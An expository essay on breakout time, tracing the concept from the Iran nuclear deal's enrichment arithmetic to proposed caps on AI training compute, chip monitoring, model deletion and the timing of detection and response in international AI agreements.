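# Breakout time and reversibility in staged limits on AI capability

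## Breakout time in nuclear arms control and why it is being applied to AI

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to abandon the limits on its nuclear programme. American negotiators used it as their yardstick for the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's uranium enrichment. People who design limits on AI have since adopted it, and one 2026 proposal for an AI pause uses it directly. More generally, breakout time is the time a party would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to get from what the agreement permits to the capability it is meant to prevent.

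Two rival states might agree to cut back their most advanced AI in stages, with one closing a set of data centres in the spring and the other promising to do the same in the autumn. If the second state instead spends the summer training a more capable system, the first may never regain its position, and no court or police force will restore it. Before closing anything, the first state therefore wants to know how quickly its rival could get ahead by cheating, and whether there would be time to notice and respond.

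Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how it arises between states that have no higher authority to enforce a bargain. Two states repeatedly divide something valuable, and either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share, though fighting destroys part of the prize. If power is about to shift, the rising state would like to avoid war by promising its rival generous terms later. But it will have an incentive to break that promise once it is strong, and its rival knows this. If the shift in power is larger than what the two would save by not fighting, the bargain fails even when each side judges the other's strength correctly. In the simplest version, with patient states, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the coming rise in the other state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize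 that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough for the declining state to fight.

Disarmament produces shifts of this kind because what a state gives up is a source of its strength. Powell considers that case too, with Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples. He finds that a series of small concessions need not end in war if each moves the balance only a little, but large, sudden shifts break the bargain. This is a reason to reduce in stages and to measure the size of each stage. However, the result comes from a model of war over territory, and nobody has a good way to estimate Δ for a closed data centre.

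### What an agreement on AI could limit

A modern AI model depends on chips, the numbers that make up the trained model, methods and people, and an agreement could try to limit any of these. The chips are specialised processors, which developers run by the tens of thousands in data centres. Their processing power is called compute. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Because chips are physical objects, an inspector can count them, and a state can lock them up, ship them abroad or destroy them.

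Training uses that compute to gradually adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it. Algorithms here are the methods developers use to design and train models, and a better method reaches the same capability with less compute. Published papers and code contain part of that knowledge. The rest, which inspectors cannot seal, is engineers' knowledge of which approaches failed and how to keep a long training run from going wrong.

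Nuclear negotiators faced a similar mixture of machines, material and know-how. With Iran, they counted the machines and material and expressed the result as a length of time.

### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Fuel for power stations usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the two isotopes. Each one separates them only slightly, so plants connect hundreds of them in cascades. A cascade produces an enriched stream and a depleted one, known as tails. The same equipment can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, as Defense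 One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) points out, depending on how the operator runs it.

The calculation begins with the amount needed for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, uses a standard "significant quantity". Analysts render it as 25 to 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Next comes the effort of producing that amount, in separative work units (SWU). The essay *Coming Up Short* takes a reader through the arithmetic in simplified form. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, then nothing may go missing:

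F = P + T

f·F = p·P + t·T

and the work required is

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)).

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either, so the formula measures how much separation the plant has done. With 0.3 per cent left in the tails, each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 SWU. Producing 25 to 27 kilograms therefore takes about 4,800 to 5,200 SWU. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, gives the round figure of 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

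Breakout time, in years, is the separative work needed for one bomb divided by the separative work a state's centrifuges can do in a year.

### How the 2015 deal came to one year

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time ranged from a few weeks to three months. According to Defense One, American negotiators had instructions to lengthen this to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and to a stockpile of 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent.

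Heinonen gives the IR-1's observed performance as 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 machines would take just under twelve months to produce 5,000 SWU. They would take about thirteen months at 0.9 SWU and nearly sixteen at 0.75.

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also reaches twelve months, but from different inputs. It assumes a smaller bomb, with 16 kilograms in the finished core, which requires only 4,000 SWU, and a weaker centrifuge, at 0.79 SWU a year. These two differences cancel out. Pairing the small bomb with the stronger centrifuge would give nine and a half months, and pairing the large bomb with the weaker centrifuge would give fifteen. The "one year" of the public debate was therefore the middle of a fairly wide range, and it depended on judgements about Iranian bomb design that no inspector could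 check.

Starting from natural uranium also takes longer, because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent it is one in 27, so the plant has already removed about 113 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235 and has only about 26 left to remove. *Coming Up Short* puts the work at 4.7 SWU for each kilogram of 3.67 per cent uranium. A bomb takes about 1,000 kilograms of that material, or 4,700 SWU, and enriching it to 90 per cent takes only another 1,000 SWU. (The total is higher than 5,000 because this two-step route discards a good deal of uranium-235 in the second set of tails.) By 20 per cent, about nine-tenths of the work is done, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

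A state with a stockpile of low-enriched uranium has therefore banked most of the work. The Wisconsin Project's estimates, in months, show how much difference this makes:

| IR-1 centrifuges running | From natural uranium | From a sufficient low-enriched stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 6,104 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5,060 | 12 | 2.9 |

This is why the deal capped the uranium stockpile as well as the number of centrifuges. The 300 kilograms Iran was allowed is less than a third of the roughly 1,000 needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to make the rest first. *Coming Up Short* simulates the attempt month by month. Iran starts with 5,000 SWU of yearly capacity and the permitted 300 kilograms, and adds two cascades of about 170 old centrifuges every month. It reaches 1,000 kilograms at the end of the seventh month. Enriching that uranium to 90 per cent would take just under two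 more months if the operators could rearrange all the cascades at once. They could not, and by the essay's admittedly hand-waving estimate, the delay brings the total nearer to a year.

The two caps are partly interchangeable, since storing less uranium allows more centrifuges for the same breakout time, and vice versa. But the uranium cap is harder to keep. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, testimony to the US Senate, calculated that the permitted centrifuges would produce about 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, a third of the allowance, so Iran would have to dilute, export or stop producing almost continuously. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a hostile analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, made this a central objection. Iran could shorten its breakout time under a uranium cap just by ceasing to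 hand material over and claiming problems at the conversion plant, whereas under a centrifuge cap it would have to install more machines. Heinonen called the slow version of this "creep-out", and thought he could already see it in Iran's stock under the 2013 interim accord. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, by a former negotiator, replied that Iran had reduced the stock by each deadline it faced.

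Albright warned that after year fifteen, with the main restrictions gone and better centrifuges in place, the one-year breakout time could shrink to days. It shrank sooner than that because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By March 2022 a State Department official was speaking of as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Restoring the old limits would no longer restore the one-year breakout time. *Coming Up Short* reruns its simulation of those limits with Iran's recent installation rate of six cascades a month and machines of about 6 SWU each, and breakout time falls to four or five months. Removing all of Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium raises it only to six or seven. That assumes Iran has enough new centrifuges in store or can make them quickly,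 which is uncertain after two rounds of bombing. Even so, limits cannot reduce Iran's starting capacity below zero, and breakout from zero takes less time as Iran installs centrifuges faster and the machines improve.

### Building the weapon, and building it in secret

A country with enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb still has to turn the gas into powder and then metal, machine a core, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the whole into something that can carry it. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) estimated that this would take a further 6 to 18 months. Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need several months, while a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the whole effort at about two years.

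Whether to add these months to the breakout time depends on whether a state can work on weaponisation while it produces the fissile material. US intelligence assumed in 2015 that it could, and so estimated that a complete weapon would take about a year, even though each task would take a year by itself. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* adds that a state could make the non-nuclear parts on a laboratory scale, where they would be hard to detect. If so, the uranium is the last thing anyone can monitor reliably, and the narrow definition looks much less arbitrary than its critics suggest.

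A single bomb is also of doubtful use. Every nuclear-armed state has tested, or in Israel's case seems to have tested, and a test uses up the bomb. FPRI argued that even three bombs' worth of uranium would be a gamble for Iran, because its programme seldom got things right the first time. Brookings defended the one-year figure but conceded that a state with one crude device and no second makes itself a target. If Iran would need material for several weapons before it dared to move, its real breakout time is a multiple of the published figure.

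All of this concerns an open dash at plants the inspectors know about. The alternative is "sneak-out", in which a state builds a second, secret set of plants. *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (Acton, 2014) made the best-known case that this is the danger to worry about. The IAEA had found six countries in violation of their non-proliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. Each had carried on secret activities that it should have reported, and none had tried to seize declared material that inspectors were monitoring. Iran built its enrichment plants at Natanz and later near Qom in secret, and acknowledged them only when others had exposed them or were about to. American intelligence agencies also judged a covert route more probable than an open one, but the one-year estimate did not cover it.

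The record is strong evidence that cheats prefer secrecy, but inspections helped produce that preference. Acton attributes it to how well the IAEA monitors what states declare. If a treaty allowed so much declared capacity that a dash took only days, open breakout might look attractive. Albright expected this in the deal's later years, when inspectors could fail to detect production of the first bomb's worth of material until it was complete. North Korea, one of Acton's six, had renounced its 1994 agreement with the United States by 2004 and was building weapons, and the United States was poorly placed to stop it.

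Limits on open and secret work also affect each other. FPRI argued that a large legal programme gives cover for illicit purchases, and that advanced centrifuges allow hidden plants to be smaller. But the Brookings negotiator opposed the demand that Iran destroy its surplus centrifuges, because Iran would then have needed a factory to replace those that wore out. Production for a secret site would be harder to spot if such a factory were running.

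### What a longer breakout time buys

The one-year target was a political choice rather than a figure derived from physics. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told a Washington panel in May 2014 that the length of the breakout time would "come down to a political judgment", with some people content with six months and others wanting two years. *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (Common Dreams, 2014) reported the remark as a sign that domestic pressure was driving the demand. Gary Samore, formerly the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, said the administration needed a one-year breakout time to sell the deal to Congress and allies.

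A number chosen for political reasons can still be useful, depending on what one could do with the extra months, and critics disagree about that. Greg Thielmann and Robert Wright, in Slate's *The Trouble With "Breakout Capacity"* (2014), thought the extra months would be of very little use. The United States and Israel had surely planned the bombing already, they argued, and could strike within weeks of discovering a dash. Russia and China would block any approval by the UN Security Council whether the dash took two months or six. Since the United States could act in time either way, they thought it should not lose a deal over the number of centrifuges. It should instead insist on inspections, without which it might not know that a dash had started. Crisis Group agreed that it made little practical difference whether breakout took six, twelve or twenty-four months.

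Brookings' *Deterring an Iranian nuclear breakout*, published in February 2015, argues that a year is long enough to try diplomacy and sanctions before turning to force, and that a state expecting quick detection and a decisive response will probably not attempt a breakout. FPRI disputed this, questioning why a government that had thrown out the inspectors and started racing for a bomb would be open to persuasion halfway through. Such a government might be more reluctant to start if it knew that bombing was the only response available.

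These writers all have the arithmetic right but disagree about the response, and a breakout time can only be judged against the response it is meant to allow. A government that would bomb within a month needs no more than two months, while one that must first win over allies and exhaust sanctions may find a year barely enough.

FPRI's more technical objection holds up better. The published figure assumed that surplus centrifuges would stay in storage throughout a year-long breakout attempt. Experts at Albright's institute could not think of any way to disable them that would take Iran more than six months to undo, and North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected. The Brookings negotiator replied that Iran had installed a little over 5,000 machines between November 2011 and November 2012, and another 6,000 in the following year. Iran had never come near installing the 13,000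 it would have in storage, and centrifuges installed in a hurry tend to break. That is a fair answer for a normal year, but it is less reassuring if a state has practised installing them quickly.

One objection to breakout time is that it measures a state's capability, not its intent. Iran's breakout time was below six months for about four years before the deal, and it did not build a bomb. Between 2019 and mid-2020 it fell from twelve months to between three and six, but the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran had decided to go further. Iran announced each breach in advance and seemed to want relief from sanctions. A short or falling breakout time did not predict a bomb in either period. The State Department defended the measure in 2021 as "a useful metric to help quantify" negotiating goals. It served that purpose well because it let negotiators compare limits on centrifuges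 with limits on kilograms of enriched uranium in a common unit.

### Breakout time and latency

Nuclear latency, which people often confuse with breakout time, is a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes it as a spectrum that covers both skills and equipment. At the low end, a country might mine uranium and run a research reactor. At the high end, it has large enrichment plants, experts in the right kind of explosives, and suitable missiles. Breakout time is a narrower measure of how long a country would need to get from a particular stock of machines and material to a particular quantity of fissile material. An agreement can lengthen breakout time by shipping uranium abroad while leaving the engineers, and most of the latency, in place. Many latent countries don't want a bomb. Those that deliberately cultivate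 the option are "hedging", and the article counts Iran among them.

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear latency makes a country safer. Matthew Fuhrmann argues that it can deter attack if the country is able to produce fissile material, has a great deal at stake, and does not have an unmistakable weapons programme. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Elizabeth Whitlark find that latency brings more pressure and a greater risk of preventive action. Tristan Volpe argues that countries with a moderate level of latency are best placed to extract concessions, because a country very close to the bomb can threaten convincingly but can no longer convincingly promise to hold back.

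From 2023 to 2025, Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions. Its officials openly threatened, for the first time, to build nuclear weapons if its enemies crossed certain lines. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week, and in June Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* concludes that the programme had invited the attack it was supposed to deter. One case cannot settle the dispute, and Iran's missiles and allied militias had been losing their power to deter over the same months. But the attack closely fits Powell's mechanism. Iran was close to a large, sudden gain in power and could not credibly promise to forgo it, and its adversaries struck while they still had the advantage.

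The strikes also eliminated most of the information needed to calculate Iran's breakout time. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and American and Israeli aircraft began attacking again in February 2026. The agency believes that about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent are still in the country, and Iran's foreign minister has said that its enriched uranium lies under rubble. Without a count of working centrifuges, nobody outside Iran can now estimate its breakout time with much confidence.

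### From centrifuges to chips

Breakout time for AI is calculated the same way, by dividing the work required by the rate at which a party can do it. The compute needed to train a dangerous model replaces separative work, and the compute a party can use in a month replaces the capacity of its centrifuges. Saved weights correspond to low-enriched uranium because they preserve work already done. A party that keeps a model just short of the forbidden capability has already done much of the training needed to reach it.

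The inputs to a breakout estimate are harder to pin down for AI. Physics determines the separative work needed for a given bomb design and level of waste, but better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given AI capability. Shipping uranium to Russia removes it from Iran's stockpile, whereas a state that surrenders a model's weights may have kept a copy. AI also has no agreed quantity, comparable to the 25 kilograms, at which a model becomes dangerous.

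As of late 2026, there are proposals and talks but no binding international cap on AI chips, training runs or models. In September, leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace. Leicht and Singer (2026) noted at the time, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that President Trump had shown no interest, Beijing had rejected the idea, and the science of verifying such limits was still young.

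## Defining the dangerous capability and the time needed to respond

The one-year breakout time for Iran was based on fairly definite assumptions: a known stock of centrifuges and uranium, open work at declared plants, and an endpoint of enough material for one bomb. Nobody has agreed on similar assumptions for AI. "Two years to breakout" could describe a government using every chip in the country on a model it already has, or a small team starting again with hidden equipment, and these cases require very different precautions.

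To estimate how long a party would need to get from what an AI agreement permits to the capability the agreement is meant to prevent, an analyst has to specify the starting point, the end point, the party and its resources, and whether it works openly or in secret.

### The starting point and the end point

The starting point is the best model the party is allowed to keep and the chips it is allowed to use, but in practice it may have more. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, so two governments that delete their own best models can still start from the best published one. A party may also hold chips it never declared. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had supplied China with between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent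 is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. If a party had a reserve like that, a calculation based only on declared chips would overestimate its breakout time.

People disagree more about the end point, partly because they fear different things. The end point could be a model that carries out AI research by itself, or one that helps a small group make a weapon of mass destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is concerned with AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A developer might reach these capabilities years apart, and nobody can be sure of the order beforehand.

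Drafters of agreements often use training compute as a stand-in for capability. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which would ban training runs above a set size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and the other two at 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so a cluster that could reach the lowest in a day would need nearly three years to reach the highest.

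Better monitoring would not settle where to set the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that even a perfect check that a model used fewer than some number of operations would not show whether that number is low enough to keep people safe. Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would avoid relying on operation counts as a proxy, but Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), judged the science of such tests to be at an early stage. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that several groups should have a say in setting them. The parties' interests also conflict, because a leader would want the limit set just above its best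 model, while a follower would want room to catch up.

It also takes time to put a dangerous model to use, much as it takes time to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. A breakout estimate may count only the time until training ends, or the time until the model has given its owner a decisive advantage.

### Who breaks out, and whether they hide it

An agreement's breakout time depends on who violates it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with good security and hidden data centres. An established AI company, known to inspectors and mostly law-abiding, might carry on with forbidden work. Academics or poorly funded researchers might also continue, though they would probably progress slowly unless they found an entirely new approach to AI.

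Whether a government breaks out openly or in secret matters at least as much. If it expels the inspectors, it can use every chip on its territory, but everybody will know that it has started. Cheating in secret gives it more time before anyone reacts, but it can use only the chips it can hide.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly monitor nearly all AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It also estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is reassuring about hidden chips, but it does not apply to a government that seizes the monitored data centres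 on its own soil. Such a government would have far more than 1.5 per cent of the world's chips and could move much faster.

### A pause defined by its distance from danger

A proposal posted on the online forum LessWrong in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, uses breakout time to set the limit for an AI pause. It would permit only models that a skilled and well-funded team would still need at least a set length of time to develop into dangerous ones. Other plans would freeze models at today's level, forbid a particular dangerous capability, or cap each developer's chips and training runs.

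AI models already help engineers build their successors, so progress speeds up. Getting from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than getting from 60 to 80. A model at 80 per cent might be harmless in itself but still leave too little time to catch someone who continued from there.

The proposal treats two capabilities as the end point. One is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help. The other is carrying out biological attacks on people, for instance by helping to create and release a new virus. The author asks for a breakout time of at least two to three years, to be confident that the true figure is at least one. Aiming for three years and getting one would be much better than aiming for one and getting four months. A year would give slow institutions time to react, though the author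 admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

In both of those examples the estimate is three times too long. If errors of that size are likely, the lower end of the target is too short, because an estimated two years could turn out to be eight months.

The author also believed that AI was only one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, so a pause at the existing frontier would probably not leave enough time. The author therefore proposed destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Mythos/Fable 5.1, then among the most advanced models of OpenAI and Anthropic. This would also slow companies that train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a shortcut called distillation. But open-weight models, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind the leaders, would remain.

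Adding those months to the one or two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. This is a rough estimate, because work would go more slowly without the deleted models to help. Still, it suggests that deleting models alone would not secure three years, and that chip limits would have to provide the rest. The author regards limits on models and chips as partly interchangeable, as limits on uranium and centrifuges were for Iran. For example, permitting GPT-6 with a given cap on chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting Fable 5.0 with twice the cap.

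The limits would also tighten when circumstances changed. In the author's toy example, the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20 per cent more powerful than Model 7, and then somebody leaks a method that makes AI development 20 per cent more efficient. The body overseeing the pause should then strongly consider having Model 8 destroyed and moving the limit back to Model 7. If somebody published a model above the limit, nobody could recall it, so the overseers would cut the number of chips each organisation may hold.

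A fixed limit would lose its value as methods improved, so a rule of this kind seems necessary, but it would be very hard to carry out. Governments would have to agree in advance to delete models they had been using lawfully whenever an outside body changed its estimate, and each deletion would reopen the question of who goes first. Inspectors also cannot measure breakout time directly. The Iran deal instead limited centrifuges and kilograms of enriched uranium, and left analysts to estimate how many months of breakout time those limits gave. Negotiators could similarly agree on a breakout time for AI, convert it into limits on models and chips, and revise those limits at fixed intervals.

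### How far the comparison with uranium holds

The LessWrong post contrasts AI with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not help a state produce the other half. This is true of the amount of uranium at a fixed level of enrichment, but not of enrichment itself, because most of the work comes early and the last stretch is quick for uranium too. The Iran deal kept enrichment low for much the same reason that the proposal would keep AI models well short of dangerous capability.

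The main difference between uranium enrichment and AI development is the rate of work. As enrichment rises, less work remains, but a given set of centrifuges keeps separating isotopes at the same rate. In AI, the rate can also rise, because a better model is a better research assistant. The effect could be large. In an illustrative calibration in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), going from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes about 3 of those months.

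Nobody knows the shape of this curve, though the one for uranium can be calculated. It depends largely on whether AI research is limited more by researchers or by chips, and Scher notes that this question has no settled public answer. If chips are the main constraint, a party with thousands of automated researchers and a strict chip limit would spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Progress would then accelerate less than the LessWrong author fears, and chip limits would be more useful.

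### Comparing breakout time with response time

Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on what the other side has to do in the meantime. Let T be the rival's breakout time. Let D be the delay before the responder detects the violation, L the further delay before it decides what to do, and C its own reconstitution time, meaning the time it needs to restore what it gave up under the agreement. The responder is safe only if

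D + L + C < T.

The left-hand side is the response time. If it is longer than T, the difference is the responder's exposure. Suppose a rival could break out in 12 months, and the responder would need 4 months to detect the breakout, 2 to decide what to do and 5 to restore its own programme. The responder would finish with a month to spare. If detection took 7 months instead of 4, it would finish two months too late.

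This calculation leaves a good deal out. It assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one ends, although a government could start recalling engineers and powering up data centres while its leaders were still arguing. It also assumes that the responder wants to catch up. A responder that uses sanctions, a cyberattack or an air strike on the rival's data centres may not need C, and could replace it with the time the measure takes to work. If the measure only slows the rival, it lengthens T. However, a government that plans to use force has to know where the project is, and finding that out may take much longer than learning that the project exists.

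T and D must also describe the same breakout. It would be a mistake to combine the decade that a small hidden project might need with the time inspectors would take to notice that they had been expelled. Each route needs its own calculation. So does each party, because the side that has given up more will usually have a larger C.

The decision delay depends on how much doubt a government can tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than a seismic expert's estimate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

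Daley sketches an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, which should shorten L. But leaders would still have to believe the evidence of a breach, and a rival would have a strong incentive to offer innocent explanations for it.

### How long detection might take

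Recent studies of verification mostly estimate what inspectors could find, and seldom how many months it would take them. Whether they could find a hidden data centre depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and with 100 the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container.

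The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of satellite images, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but a state that deliberately hides its data centres could make them harder to find. The two researchers cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Research on new methods is much harder to find. Scher cites an earlier analysis of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale, and those experiments are easier to notice. By then, though, a secret team may have finished much of its preparation,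 leaving less breakout time than the negotiators calculated.

Monitoring is more promising at declared data centres, but the best tools for it are not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could set these up with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The other three are security features built into chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A cheat could probably get round all three until engineers make substantial progress on them.

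The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts' views on verification through hardware range from believing it could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars to believing it is impossible. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away if governments let them in. An agreement signed soon would have to start with these methods, so its designers should not assume the detection delay that later technology might allow.

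Some cheating may never be detected. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an audit of how AI companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. They believe additional safeguards could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If a company could divert 6 per cent of its chips unnoticed, and work slowed in proportion, a job that takes one month on all its chips would take about 17 months on the diverted ones. D would have no end in this case, so making decisions faster would not help. The only protection would be to make T long enough that a project of that size could not succeed while the agreement lasted.

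### Why a single number misleads

Comparing best guesses can make an agreement look safer than it is. Suppose the responder probably needs 12 months but could need anything from 6 to 24, and its rival probably needs 18 months to break out but could need anything from 6 to 54. The central figures leave a six-month margin. But if these are 90 per cent ranges, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the response will come too late about 30 per cent of the time. Raising the central breakout time to two years cuts the risk to about 19 per cent, and raising it to three years cuts the risk to about 8 per cent.

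The inputs to this calculation are invented, except that the range for breakout time uses the LessWrong author's factor of three. The results support the upper end of the author's target. In reality, the errors would not be fully independent, because a leaked method could help both the rival to break out and the responder to catch up.

Epoch AI's work on smuggled chips is a good model for presenting an estimate. It gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent range, and lists the main sources of uncertainty, including how much smuggling goes undetected and how many of the missing chips ended up in China. The top of the range is about five and a half times the bottom. If a hidden project's speed were proportional to its chips, its breakout time would be uncertain by the same factor, even without counting uncertainty about algorithms or staff.

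A published breakout time should include a low, a central and a high estimate, and the probability that the true value lies between the low and the high. Experts may also disagree about which capability is the end point. If one fears automated research and another fears biological weapons, separate ranges for the two would be more useful than an average, which would not measure the time to either. An agreement meant to prevent both has to allow for whichever comes sooner. Every estimate also needs a date, because methods keep improving.

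For any published breakout figure, it is worth asking:

- Which model and how many chips does the party start with, counting open-weight models and undeclared chips?
- What exactly can it do at the end, and would it need more time to put that capability to use?
- Who is breaking out, and are they working openly or in secret?
- Do the breakout time and the detection delay describe the same kind of cheating?
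- Which response do the analysts have in mind, and how long would it take?
- Would the responder still be in time if the shortest plausible breakout time were the true one?
- How old is the estimate, and which new methods or published models have appeared since?

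## Estimating how fast a cap on computing power could be reversed

A compute cap limits how much compute a training run may use, or how many chips a party may hold, but the chips still exist, so the cap is easy to reverse. Iran would have had to take its surplus centrifuges out of storage and install them, whereas capped AI chips are usually already running in a data centre, doing other work. A government that abandons the cap has to decide to do so, switch the chips to a training run and wait for it to finish. The run takes up most of the breakout time, and anyone can estimate its length with a short calculation.

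### What different caps leave available

A cap on the size of training runs forbids any run above a set number of FLOP. The party keeps its chips, staff and existing models, and can do as many smaller runs as it likes. With 100,000 chips, it could complete about a hundred runs a month, each just below 10²⁴ FLOP, and learn a good deal from them. It could also split one large run into several small ones, unless the cap applies to the total training a model has received.

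A cap on the number of chips slows a party's work in proportion, so a party with half as many chips needs twice as long. The effect depends heavily on who counts as a party. If the cap applies to each company, a government can get around it by pooling several companies' chips or by requisitioning chips from firms that do not develop leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A cap on a whole country would be tighter, but the surplus chips would have to go abroad or into storage, so the agreement would then involve removing chips as well as capping them.

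An agreement could instead cap the share of a company's chips used for research, which the audit proposed by Dean and Larsen would check. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research and development. A 10 per cent cap would leave it about 174,000 for research, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 days. The rest would serve customers, and the company could return them to research by reassigning jobs. Customers would notice if most of the service disappeared, which offers some protection against a sudden reversal.

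### The limits in one draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, using at most 10²³ FLOP per run.

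The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. This requirement supports the limits on training because a large training run on 16 H100s would be impractically slow.

The ban starts at a low level. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they wanted to leave room for improvements in methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships so tightly that the signatories had to scrap dozens.

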